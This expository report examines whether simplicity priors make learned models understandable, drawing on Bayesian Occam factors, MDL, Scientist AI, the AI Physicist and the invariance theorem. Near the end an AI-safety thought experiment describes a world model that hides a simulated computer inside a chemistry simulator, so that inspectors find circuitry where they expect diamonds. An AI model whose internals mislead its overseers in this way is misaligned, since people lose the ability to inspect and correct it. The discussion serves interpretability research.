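# Simplicity as a route to understanding learned models, and its limits

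## What a simplicity prior is, and what it means to understand a model

In machine learning, a computer uses data to build a model that turns inputs into predictions. The model can be a rule, an equation, or a neural network (a large web of adjustable numbers, called weights). For any finite amount of data, many models fit equally well but disagree about cases nobody has seen yet. Anyone who has to rely on one must decide which to trust and ask whether they can check it. Choosing the simplest model that fits is an old policy, usually called Occam's razor. Some researchers hope it will also help with checking, because people should be able to read a simple model.

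MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, asks what comes next in the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. A popular answer is 15 and 19, because each number is the previous one plus 4. Another rule gets the next number from each number x by computing −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, which continues the sequence with −19.9 and 1043.8. Both rules fit the four numbers exactly, but hardly anyone would bet on the second. Bayesian statistics gives a reason for that reluctance and a figure for how strong it should be.

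### Hypotheses, priors and bits

A hypothesis is a candidate account of how the data came about. Its prior is the probability that a person or program gives it before seeing the data. Its likelihood is the probability that the data would have come out as they did if the hypothesis were true, and its posterior is the probability it has once the data are in. Bayes' theorem makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so for two hypotheses H1 and H2 and data D:

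odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H2. The likelihood ratio is P(D | H1), the probability of the data if H1 is true, divided by P(D | H2). A simplicity prior is a rule for setting the odds before we see the data. It gives the simpler hypothesis the higher probability.

Such a rule needs a unit of simplicity, usually the bit. An event of probability 1/2 carries one bit, an event of probability 1/8 carries three, and in general an event of probability P carries L = −log₂ P bits. To turn lengths back into probabilities, we can write each hypothesis in a fixed language and give a hypothesis of L bits a weight of 2^−L. The weights add up to no more than one, as long as no hypothesis's code begins another's. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten bits more than its rival starts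 with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and one that takes twenty bits more starts with about a millionth.

The number of bits is the hypothesis's description length. When the language is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. One line of code can print a million alternating zeros and ones, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. A million random digits almost certainly have a high Kolmogorov complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains them all. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language. No algorithm can compute it for every object, and someone who has found a short program usually cannot prove that no shorter one exists, so working systems use substitutes.

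The best known substitute is the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, ten years after Wallace and Boulton published a close relative of it. MDL scores a hypothesis by the length of the message needed to send the data to someone who shares your codebook. The message contains the hypothesis and then whatever the hypothesis fails to predict, so its length is L(H) + L(D | H), and MDL picks the hypothesis that minimizes this total. For a curve through scattered points, a straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to send, while a high-degree polynomial leaves almost no errors but takes many bits to state. The best total usually lies somewhere between. Since lengths and probabilities convert into each other, MacKay treats MDL and Bayesian comparison as one method in two notations, and sees no advantage in MDL beyond its use for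 teaching and for motivating priors. Some of MDL's supporters would disagree, because some of the codes they use correspond to no Bayesian prior.

Sparsity is a cruder measure. A model is sparse if few of its parts (weights, variables, causes) are non-zero. Sparse models tend to have short descriptions, since only the non-zero parts need to be listed, but a dense model can have a very short description too, as when a thousand weights all equal 0.5. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues rely on both measures in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where they propose Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that explains data and answers questions. Its prior favours compact theories, and they expect this to make it represent the world as many small causal mechanisms, each with as few variables as possible.

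Philosophers distinguished two similar kinds of simplicity before anyone measured it in bits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of things the theory says exist. Description length is closer to elegance, and sparsity is closer to parsimony.

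### Why flexible hypotheses lose even when the priors are equal

Someone whose prior does not favour simple hypotheses can still come to prefer them after seeing data, as the example of a coin shows.

We can compare two hypotheses about a coin, each with a prior of one half. Under "fair", the probability of heads is exactly one half. Under "unknown bias", it could be anything from 0 to 1, with no value favoured. If we toss the coin ten times, any particular sequence has probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024 under "fair". Under "unknown bias", we average over all possible biases, which makes every total from 0 to 10 heads equally likely, at 1/11. Sequences with the same total split that 1/11 evenly. There are 252 sequences with five heads, so each has probability 1/(11 × 252) = 1/2772. If five tosses come up heads, the observed sequence is 2772/1024, or about 2.7, times as likely under "fair" as under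 "unknown bias".

With nine heads the result reverses. Only ten sequences have nine heads, so each gets 1/110 under "unknown bias", against the same 1/1024 under "fair", and the flexible hypothesis leads by a factor of about 9.3. This case is an exercise in Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics 331-Week 2*, a set of lecture notes, which puts the probability that the coin is biased at 0.903. (The conventional significance test in the same exercise gives a p-value of about 0.02, which many readers would take for stronger evidence than odds of nine to one.)

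| Heads in ten tosses | "Fair" | "Unknown bias", averaged | Best single bias | Ahead, at equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 1/1024 | fair, 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | 1/450 | fair, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | 1/149 | unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | 1/26 | unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |

In the row for seven heads, a bias of 0.7 fits the tosses more than twice as well as a fair coin does, but "unknown bias" still scores lower than the fair coin because it also spreads probability over biases that fit poorly, such as 0.1 and 0.3. Statisticians call the averaged figure the evidence, or marginal likelihood. MacKay expresses it as the best fit the hypothesis can achieve times an "Occam factor" smaller than one. For a single adjustable number, the Occam factor is roughly the width of the range that the data leave open divided by the width of the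 range that was open beforehand. It is usually very small for a hypothesis with many adjustable numbers that can each vary widely, and for one that fits only when finely tuned.

The same arithmetic favors "add 4" for the number sequence. MacKay lets the starting number and the added number each be any whole number from −50 to 50, so the probability of −1, 3, 7, 11 under "add some whole number" is 1/101 × 1/101, or about one in ten thousand. For the cubic, he lets three fractions vary, with numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50. The probability of the same four numbers is then 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds are about forty million to one for "add 4", or about 25 bits, even without a prior penalty on cubics.

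But the simplest hypothesis does not always win. *A Note on the Evidence and Bayesian Occam’s Razor* compares several small classifiers on toy data sets and finds that their ranking depends on the data. A classifier that uses only one of the two inputs does well when the class boundary depends only on that input. One with an extra weight, which lets the boundary miss the origin, does better when the data require this. The model that treats all labellings as equally likely is the most probable when no sharp straight boundary fits.

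A reasonable objection to the coin example is that it gave half the prior probability to one exact value. If "unknown bias" had meant "somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6", the penalty would have nearly vanished. MacKay accepts that the figures depend on assumptions of this kind, but replies that every inference needs them and that the details do not change the direction of the effect.

That answer is incomplete, because the Occam factor penalises only hypotheses with free parameters. Someone who has already seen nine heads can propose "the bias is exactly 0.9". This hypothesis has no free parameters, and it gives the tosses a probability of 1/26, higher than either of the others does.

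The 2^−L prior closes this gap. Picking 0.9 out of the nine possible tenths takes about three bits, which reduces 1/26 to about 1/230, still well above the value for the fair coin. The most extreme hypothesis is that the tosses had to come out in exactly the order they did. Its likelihood is 1, but stating the order takes ten bits, so its prior weight is 1/1024. Memorising the data therefore gains nothing, because prior times likelihood is no higher than for a fair coin.

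### Trivial and substantive simplicity

Converting between probabilities and bits causes a good deal of confusion, because it gives any hypothesis with a high prior a short code in some language, and one can call the hypothesis simple for that reason alone. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, calls this "trivial simplicity". If a thousand people in a town are all equally likely to be the murderer, it takes about one bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man, and several more to establish that the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog. The first hypothesis is simpler only in the sense that it was more probable to begin with. Occam's razor is the different claim that hypotheses are more likely to be true if they score well on a measure of simplicity defined independently of their probability.

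A short online post, *Simplicity Priors are Tautological*, treats the trivial sense as the only one. It argues that any non-uniform prior already contains a bias toward simplicity, since information content is just the negative logarithm of probability. The arithmetic is right, but a reply to the post points out that a hypothesis with enormous Kolmogorov complexity can still be encoded in one bit, if the code merely points to a stored list and the hypothesis has probability one half. Code lengths are therefore informative only if the language is fixed beforehand.

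A weak bias toward short hypotheses is unavoidable. The probabilities of infinitely many programs must sum to one, so all the programs beyond some length must together have very little probability. But any one long program can still have a high prior, so this bias is much weaker than Occam's razor.

Defending the substantive claim therefore requires explaining what makes one theory simpler than another and, separately, why that should be a reason to choose it (*Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, adds that the name covers a variety of principles that share only the view that simplicity is a virtue. For neural networks, Carlsmith considers two independent measures of simplicity, which are the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in ordinary code and the number of parameters (weights) the network uses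 to encode it. He leans toward counting parameters, because this avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language and because parameters are a resource that training actually has to ration.

Only the substantive sense is useful for understanding a model. A prior that assigns half its probability to one particular network with a trillion weights makes that network a one-bit hypothesis, but doesn't make it any easier to understand.

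### Simple models, simple explanations, and three ways to understand

A simple model is one whose complete description is short, whereas a simple explanation is a short account of something that may itself be very long. The rules of Go are a simple model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that they fit on one page of code, and they fully specify which positions can follow which. Playing well takes a large neural network such as AlphaGo. A commentator may explain one of AlphaGo's moves in a sentence ("it protects the corner"), but even if the sentence is correct, the network is no smaller. Someone who reads the rules has read the whole model, but the commentator's sentence is a second, much smaller model of the network, and its reader still has to find out whether the two agree.

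Understanding also needs a definition. Bengio and colleagues ask that people understand *why* their system produces a given statement. This standard is demanding, and others are in use. A person may be able to predict a model's output, explain it, or notice when it is wrong, and the coin example shows how much these abilities can differ. The "unknown bias" hypothesis implies that, after h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). For nine heads in ten tosses, that is 10/12, or 0.83.

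Somebody who has watched the model for a while could predict that eight heads in ten flips will give about 0.75 without knowing the formula. Knowing the formula would also let them explain that the model counts heads and adjusts the result toward one half because it started with every bias equally likely.

Suppose the ten tosses alternate, starting with heads. The model counts five heads and gives a probability of one half for heads on the next toss, whereas a person looking at the sequence expects heads. Neither the model nor the fair-coin hypothesis can represent order, so the odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of "fair" correctly compare two hypotheses that are probably both wrong. Bayes' theorem ranks the hypotheses it is given and, as MacKay notes, provides no way to invent new ones. A reader could predict and explain every output of this very simple model and still miss the error, unless they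 also looked at the tosses. Knowing that the formula ignores order would at least give them a reason to check the order of the tosses.

In this report, intelligibility means how far a person can do all three. There are three views of how simplicity relates to it. The first is that a preference for simplicity makes a model readable, because short theories about a few variables are the kind scientists already write and check. The second is that simple and readable are different properties, so the shortest description of a model may be one nobody can follow. The third is that simplicity is worth having even if nobody reads the model, because it improves the model's predictions about data it has not seen.

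## The view that preferring short theories makes a machine's model readable

People who expect short theories to make a machine's model readable base this on science. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and explains an enormous range of observations, yet students learn to use it at school. If a machine also had to explain its data with short theories, its model of the world might be as readable as a textbook. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the proposal for Scientist AI, contains the most detailed argument for this view.

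### From short theories to small mechanisms

Scientist AI has two parts, and its designers expect people to read only one, the world model. The world model proposes theories that explain the data and gives each a posterior probability. Its prior follows the 2^−L rule with no upper limit on a theory's length, so a complicated theory can still be the most probable if the data support it strongly enough.

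The theories are causal models, which list statements about the world and specify, for each one, which others directly cause it and how probable it is given those causes. For example, the statement "the grass is wet" might have two possible causes, rain and a sprinkler. Each is either present or absent, so the theory needs a table of four probabilities, one for each combination. With twenty direct causes, a full table would need 2²⁰ probabilities, or about a million. At eight bits per probability, the small table takes 32 bits and the large one about eight million. A formula could replace the large table, but it would still have to include all twenty causes.

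A prior against long theories favors many small mechanisms with few causes each. It also favors useful abstractions, such as "a storm passed in the night", which explains the wet grass, the wet road and the fallen branches. Stating this once takes fewer bits than linking every pair of observations separately. Scientists also write explanations of this kind, in words or mathematics, so the designers expect the machine's theories to be readable.

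### Why a neural network still gives the answers

Someone who has a theory may still be unable to answer questions with it. In the grass example, the theory directly gives the probability that the grass is wet if it rained. The probability that it rained if the grass is wet is harder to compute, because snow, sleet or a sprinkler could also have wet the grass, and the calculation has to include every combination of these causes. With thirty unknown yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion combinations.

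The second part of Scientist AI, the inference machine, is a neural network that approximates these sums. It learns from examples that the world model generates, so it can train on as many as the computing budget allows without more observations of the real world. The network can also be as large as the budget allows, because the length penalty applies only to the theories.

The network still affects which theories the system favors. Scoring a theory requires its likelihood, which only the network can estimate for theories of realistic size. If a theory's predictions take too much computation to work out, the network underestimates its likelihood. This lowers the theory's posterior, even if the theory is true.

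The designers' example is quantum physics. Its equations are very short, and in principle they determine how every molecule behaves. But nobody can solve them exactly for a large molecule, and even approximate simulations require too much computation as the molecule grows. Chemistry uses rougher rules that apply to fewer cases but take far less computation, so the machine would come to rely on chemistry for large molecules, and on the concepts of biology for still larger systems. A machine with limited computing power would arrive at something like the existing sciences, each with its own domain.

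This attractive result comes from the need to save computation, not from brevity. A preference for short theories alone would favour the quantum equations, since chemistry needs extra concepts and rules. A machine would favour chemistry because it takes less computation to use, but a theory that is easy for a large network to use may not be easy for a person. Human scientists settled on their approximations using human brains and, for most of history, pen and paper. A machine with far more computing power could settle on different ones, or do without chemistry in cases where people still need it. The argument for readability is therefore strongest for a machine whose limits resemble ours.

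### Opaque theories and intuitive answers

The designers argue that readable theories can compete with neural networks, which predict very well but have weights that mean nothing to a reader. Scientific theories, they say, are both readable and accurate, provided that people pair them with simulators and other tools for calculation. They concede that in some fields only fitting the data with machine learning has worked so far. Even there, they expect the world model to split the problem into separate mechanisms. Some of these might contain complicated numerical formulas, but a person could still see which causes lead to which effects.

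In principle, a theory could also consist of all the weights of a specialised neural network. The designers call this a last resort because such a theory would be very long, and the system would prefer any shorter theory that explained the data equally well.

The condition "equally well" is important. A network with a million weights, at eight bits per weight, takes eight million bits to write down. Suppose a competing formula takes a thousand bits, but the network's predictions save an average of one hundredth of a bit per observation. After about 800 million observations, the network has the higher posterior. A simplicity prior therefore gives long, opaque theories a lower prior probability but does not exclude them. With enough data, the short theory remains more probable only if nothing longer predicts even slightly better.

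The designers' larger concession is that the inference machine's quick answer to a particular question will often be more precise than anything a person could derive from the readable theory, and will generally remain uninterpretable. They compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but makes fast everyday guesses about water without using them, and may be unable to put those guesses into words.

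Their remedy is to let users question the system. It would give a short explanation with its answer, and the user could ask for more detail about any step. This could expose a bad argument, but the user still wouldn't be reading the computation that produced the quick answer. In the earlier Go example, the user would have the rules and a commentary but still couldn't read the network that chooses the moves.

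### The 2026 version: theories made of sentences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, restate the design with more emphasis on language. Each variable's name is now a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code that must be either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A neural network called the Predictor takes a question and its context and returns a probability. A second component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that might help with the question. The Predictor estimates how probable these are, and the system averages over several sets of them to reach its answer. The system can then show the user the statements along with the answer, much as a mathematician sketches a proof.

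The preference for short theories remains as a prior over causal models of any length. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Bengio described the goal of training as "the predictor that fits the data and has a small description length". His wording is looser than the paper's, where the short descriptions belong to the causal models rather than the predictor. The ideal predictor averages over all of these models, and the actual Predictor is a large network that approximates the average.

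Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that the unobserved variables are interpretable because they are in natural language. This argument attributes interpretability mainly to language, whereas the earlier one attributed it to brevity. But a machine that uses English sentences may not give them their English meanings. A network could treat "this drug is safe" as if it meant "the manufacturer says this drug is safe", since the two would usually both be true or both be false.

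Bengio and colleagues have two safeguards against this. First, they label the training data to distinguish claims somebody made from established facts. A page from the Flat Earth Society, for example, is labeled as something the society said. Second, whenever the system explains such a record, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the possible explanations, so the Predictor has to assign a probability to the claim itself.

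The other safeguard is an argument from compression. A sentence about a drug is connected to translations, paraphrases, measurements and other people's contradictory claims. If the network represents the sentence by its ordinary meaning, that one representation helps explain all of these. A meaning private to the network would take extra bits to specify and would fit fewer of the records, so training should eliminate it.

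This argument is persuasive for meanings that are badly wrong. It is weaker for a meaning that departs from the ordinary one only in rare cases, because few records would then count against it. The authors list adequate semantics among their assumptions, and suggest testing it by checking whether the system gives consistent answers to paraphrased and translated questions. They report no such tests. They also accept that the network could contain beliefs that never appear as statements, which Bengio repeated in the interview. (Whether a simplicity prior also keeps out hidden goals is a separate question.)

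Nobody has yet built a large system of this kind. According to the 2025 paper, the methods for generating causal theories had worked only in narrow domains, where the theories were short enough for a fairly small network to produce. In the interview, Bengio said the first demonstrations were still planned, and would be done by adapting existing models and by training small ones from scratch.

### The AI Physicist

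A much smaller system had already turned neural networks into readable formulas. Wu and Tegmark (2018), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, built a program that modeled the motion of a ball in simulated two-dimensional worlds. Each world had regions with different forces, such as gravity, springs and electromagnetic fields, and the ball also bounced off walls. Given only the ball's sequence of positions, the program had to predict each position from the previous two and find the boundaries between regions.

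The program starts by training several small neural networks. For each data point, its scoring rule most strongly adjusts the network that already predicts that point best, so each network specialises in one region. The program then applies an approximate form of minimum description length. It encodes a fraction m/n in log₂[(1 + |m|)n] bits, so 3/2 takes three bits, while a decimal such as 1.4999917 takes about 33 at the program's usual precision. The program replaces the decimal with the fraction if the saving in bits outweighs any increase in error.

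In one region, the program first reduced a three-layer network to a formula with ten numbers, among them −0.99999994 and 1.99999990. This took 212.7 bits. After rounding, the formula took 55.6 bits, and its horizontal part was:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + 0.010882

The ball's step grows by the same amount each time, which is how an object moves under a constant force. The vertical part has the same form with a different constant. Under the program's coding rules, the two constants take up about 50 of the 55.6 bits, so the law needs only about five. The program then compared the formulas from different regions and replaced the constants with adjustable parameters, which gave it a general law for uniform gravity.

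Wu and Tegmark counted a region as solved only if the AI Physicist found every whole number and fraction exactly and every other number to within one part in ten thousand. By this standard, it solved 92.5% of 40 worlds, while an ordinary neural network of similar size solved none. The ordinary network had little chance of passing because it had no step for rounding its weights. Prediction error is a fairer comparison, and the AI Physicist's typical squared error was about ten billion times smaller. Its prediction formulas had a median length of 199 bits, compared with 11,339 for the ordinary network.

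These results show that minimising description length can produce a formula a physicist would recognise without losing accuracy. But Wu and Tegmark built the worlds from short laws, so each world had a short law to find. The accuracy figures also exclude the small regions near boundaries and bounces, where the motion was harder to learn. In a harder test with a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, the program solved no world exactly, and its prediction error was about the same as the ordinary network's.

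Even in the solved worlds, only part of each theory became readable. A theory in this system has a formula for the motion and a classifier that determines where the formula applies. The program simplified the formulas but left the classifiers as neural networks, and Wu and Tegmark list simplifying the classifiers as future work. Someone could learn how the ball falls by reading the gravity formula, but would have to rely on a neural network to determine where that formula applies.

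### A world-model written as a program

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, wants to do the same for the world as a whole by building a stand-alone symbolic model, separate from any agent that might act on it. Reading it would be slow, like studying a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, but the reader would not have to solve deep scientific problems first.

Ruthenis cites human understanding as a counterexample to the objection that any good model of the world must be a mess. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand cells, economies and large programs. They do this by dividing something complicated into parts, understanding each part, and then treating it as a single unit. Each step is simple for someone who has taken the earlier ones. Ruthenis concludes that the world has a layered structure that makes this possible, so a machine could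 find that structure too.

In a layered description, anything that many parts have in common appears only once, at a higher level. Ruthenis argues that such a description is also the shortest complete description of the world. A sufficiently good compression program should therefore find the layers without any instructions about what people find readable.

Ruthenis would measure a theory's length in a language people know, such as Python, so that the result isn't in some alien code. If another language described the world more compactly, the program would first have to define that language in Python, as briefly as possible. A neural network would be a poor choice because every weight adds to the length. The shortest option should instead be a chain of small definitions that a reader could follow from familiar terms to new ones.

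The example of the human mind supports less than Ruthenis needs, because it shows only that some useful knowledge comes in parts that a person can put into words. Other human knowledge doesn't, such as the physicist's ability to judge flowing water without being able to say how. Ruthenis acknowledges in a footnote that parts of our own world-models may be accessible only to intuition, and replies that it would be good enough to understand a machine's model as well as we understand our own. Even that standard may be hard to meet, because people have had a lifetime to learn their own concepts. A stranger might not be able to recover my idea of "the economy" from my brain, even though I can use it myself.

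The agenda is also far from a working method. Ruthenis divides the task into three problems and considers the theory well developed for one, learning an abstraction from many examples of it. There are only preliminary ideas for another, sorting raw data into sets from which a program could learn abstractions. A commenter who works on related methods wrote that the plan seems to need a major revolution in program induction, the field that tries to infer programs from data. Another commenter argued that there are endless facts to learn, even about wrinkled shirts, and that only a system that wants something can decide which are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could make that choice by selecting the data.

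### What the view has to assume

All of these proposals need a language that the machine and its readers share. The 2025 Scientist AI paper leaves the choice of language open, while the AI Physicist's coding rules give whole numbers and fractions short descriptions, as a physicist would want. Switching between general-purpose programming languages is known to change the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one into the other. Ruthenis uses this standard result to argue that insisting on a readable language adds at most a fixed amount to a theory's length. But if the machine writes its theory in a new language, the reader has to understand the translator before the theory makes sense.

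The view also assumes that accurate short theories exist for the things we want to know about. This assumption is most plausible in physics. The best theory of which patients will respond to a drug, for example, may be long however we write it. Legg's theorem also limits what simple prediction programs can learn in general.

Finally, the view requires that brevity help readers. In code golf, programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task, and the winning programs are notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty in a compressed world-model and hopes that practical adjustments will fix it. Those adjustments would have to reward other qualities, such as familiar names or a clear order, even when they make the program longer. Wu and Tegmark judged their formulas by length and accuracy and did not test whether people could use them to predict the ball's motion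 or notice a mistake.

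## The view that simple and readable are different properties

People who think simplicity and readability are separate properties expect a machine that searches for short theories to produce something like winning code golf entries. They begin by asking how anyone measures a theory's length.

### Length depends on the language

The standard result that Ruthenis uses to defend a readable language is called the invariance theorem. To state it exactly, let C_U(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x in language U. For any two ordinary general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

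|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof is short. Someone can write an interpreter for V in U, which lets U run any V program. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so the shortest U program is longer by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses LISP and Python as an example: a single constant covers every string, however long. (Some odd languages fall outside the theorem. Bédard mentions a universal machine that takes its programs in unary, as long rows of ones.)

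Bédard considers the constant c irrelevant for long enough strings, because a thousand bits hardly matter in a string of a billion, but a thousand bits can change which of two theories is simpler. Suppose theory A takes 2,000 bits in Python and theory B takes 2,050. Under the 2^−L prior, A starts out about a million billion times more probable. If c is 1,000 bits for Python and a second language, A could take anything from 1,000 to 3,000 bits in that language, and B from 1,050 to 3,050. If A stays at 2,000 and B drops to 1,200, B is 800 bits shorter. Since the two lengths can move in opposite directions, the theorem guarantees the order only for theories that are more than 2,000 bits apart.

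B could become shorter because the second language has a built-in command for something B uses often. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes an extreme case, in which someone copies an existing language but makes one very short program run a particular long one, a change that anybody can use to make a favourite theory short. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) is a chapter on the theory of prediction that applies the 2^−L rule to all programs. It notes that for a given sequence the difference between two machines "can be literally anything".

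More data can overcome a bad choice of language, just as it can overcome a length penalty, if the theories predict differently. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, but that their computable approximations, the only versions a real system could use, do not always converge.

Data can't settle the choice between two theories that predict equally well, and the choice between a readable theory and an unreadable one is usually of this kind. A clear version and an obscure version of the same theory make the same predictions, so the one with the shorter code is favored at the start and stays favored however much data is collected.

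An agent that chooses its own actions may also never collect the data that would correct its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from a fixed routine, and then gives no reward from then on. As long as AIXI expects even a little reward from the routine, it sticks to it and never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards.

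### Measuring length against what people know

Replacing contrived languages with ones that people already know may not settle whether A or B is simpler. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov, who expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and thought that this made the complexity of *War and Peace* practically unique. A few hundred bits are negligible for a novel that takes millions, but they could still reverse the 50-bit difference between A and B.

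"Reasonable" is also hard to define. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that requiring a language to have a short interpreter in some reference language only moves the choice to the reference language. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an objective prior, but less serious for someone who wants a readable model, because the readers are people and the reference can be whatever they already know.

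Conditional complexity makes this idea precise. C(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it also receives y. If y is an encyclopedia with six million articles, a program can point to any one of them in about 23 bits. Theories built from familiar concepts then become short, because a theory that mentions photosynthesis needs only about 23 bits for the concept instead of the thousands it would take to define it.

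Researchers have argued online about whether neural networks are simple. One, who had expected biology to be a mess but found living systems much tidier, said that people likewise find fairly simple structure whenever they look closely at neural networks. Another, who also studies the insides of networks, asked what "simple" meant. This researcher said the claim did not match their experience if "simple" meant that the structure could be described briefly to someone with human knowledge, for instance in natural language.

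The second researcher also suggested a way to measure how simple a network is in human terms. Suppose a network with 100 billion parameters has a loss, or average prediction error, of 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and a 300-kilobyte manual that a person can follow achieves 2.5. The measure would be the manual's size together with the 0.5-nat increase in loss. The second researcher counted the manual's length relative to what people already know, because ordinary compression would probably produce something unintelligible. The first researcher conceded that the structure people find is often not what they had guessed. Neither researcher had such a manual, and the second thought that opinions on the question came mostly from people's priors and from other fields.

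Measuring length relative to human knowledge is an improvement, but it rewards any use of that knowledge that saves bits. A program could take every seventh letter of the article on photosynthesis and use the result as a table of numbers. If this were shorter than a proper definition, C(x | y) would favour it. The measure also favours adding new concepts whenever they save more bits than their definitions use. This is good for accuracy but gives the reader more to learn.

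### A rule that takes eight bits

Even a theory in familiar words can have consequences that nobody can foresee. The standard example is an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change together at every step. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight answers and takes eight bits. This is Rule 110:

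| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the number 110 in binary. In words, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. A child could follow this rule to produce the rows after a single 1, which begin 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

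Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row. Predicting what it eventually does is therefore at least as hard as predicting what any computer program eventually does. Turing had already shown that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. So no general method can predict Rule 110's long-run behaviour from its starting row, even though the rule fits in one sentence.

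Bédard gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and stops at the first one that isn't. Anyone who knows what a prime is can follow and explain every step. But nobody knows whether the program ever stops, because knowing would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted.

Bédard also proves Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. One example is never recommending a fatal dose, which someone checking a medical program would want to confirm.

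Defenders of short theories can fairly answer that long programs have the same problem. These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but people often prove useful facts about particular programs. Someone who has the rule can also run it for as many steps as time and computing power allow and check each one. The eight bits specify only the rule. When Rule 110 runs a complicated program, that program is in the starting row, which may take millions of bits, and a reader who recognised the encoding could read the program there.

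I think this answer successfully defends short theories, but it means they offer less. The short rule doesn't help anyone recognise the encoding, which may be most of the work. Scientist AI's designers already accept something similar, since they leave the theories' consequences to a network they expect to remain largely unreadable.

### Short wording and few kinds of things

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* raises a different objection, that program length measures only a theory's wording. When people call a theory simple, they usually mean that it has a sparse ontology, which is close to what philosophers call parsimony. Theories that can be stated briefly often have sparse ontologies, but not always. "There are 10¹⁰⁰ kinds of particle, and the nth has mass n" fits on one line, even though it posits an enormous number of kinds. A detailed map of Norway's coast is easy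 to read and posits only land and sea, but it takes millions of bits to encode.

As an alternative, *Notes on Occam* proposes dividing the prior evenly among broad theories, then dividing each theory's share among its specific versions. This penalizes the more flexible theory, as in the coin example, without counting the symbols needed to state it. But it is hard to decide what counts as a broad theory. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy could be two broad theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles.

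The same essay suggests a compromise in which we still measure program length, but in a language that makes a theory's ontology easy to state. A commenter points out that this is possible for any ontology rich enough to support general computation, because someone can build a universal machine around it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants descriptions of the world in terms of objects and causes, but programs on a universal machine can also use those terms for something else.

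### A familiar format with an unfamiliar meaning

A thought experiment from online discussions of AI safety shows how this could happen. The designers of an AI want to inspect its model of the world and find, for example, all the diamonds in it. They give the AI a fixed quantum chemistry simulator. The AI can choose only the starting state of the simulated particles and a single rule for reading its observations, such as camera images, from the simulation's state at each moment. It searches for choices that predict what the camera has recorded. Since the designers know what the simulator's states mean, they expect to find carbon atoms arranged as diamond.

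But people build computers out of matter, so the search can find a starting state that contains a computer made of simulated matter. That computer's program could predict the camera image, and the reading rule could copy the answer from its memory.

This would probably work better than the intended model, which has to simulate every particle on the planet in the same detail. The program could treat distant oceans roughly and the room around the camera precisely, and it could include gravity, which the chemistry simulator leaves out. The designers looking for diamonds would find circuitry instead.

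Nobody could run this experiment, because the search would take an impossible amount of computation. Some milder evidence comes from practice, in a neural network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, which has special cells for storing information over time. They warned that early in training the network tends to use these cells as constant offsets instead, and that two cells may store the same information.

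One remedy is to choose a format too weak for such tricks. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, applies the same small filter across the whole picture, so it has almost no way to treat a shape differently depending on where it appears. The formulas that the AI Physicist found for a moving ball were also safe, because a line of arithmetic cannot contain a hidden computer. But a model of the whole world needs a far more powerful format. Scientist AI, for example, allows causal theories of any length.

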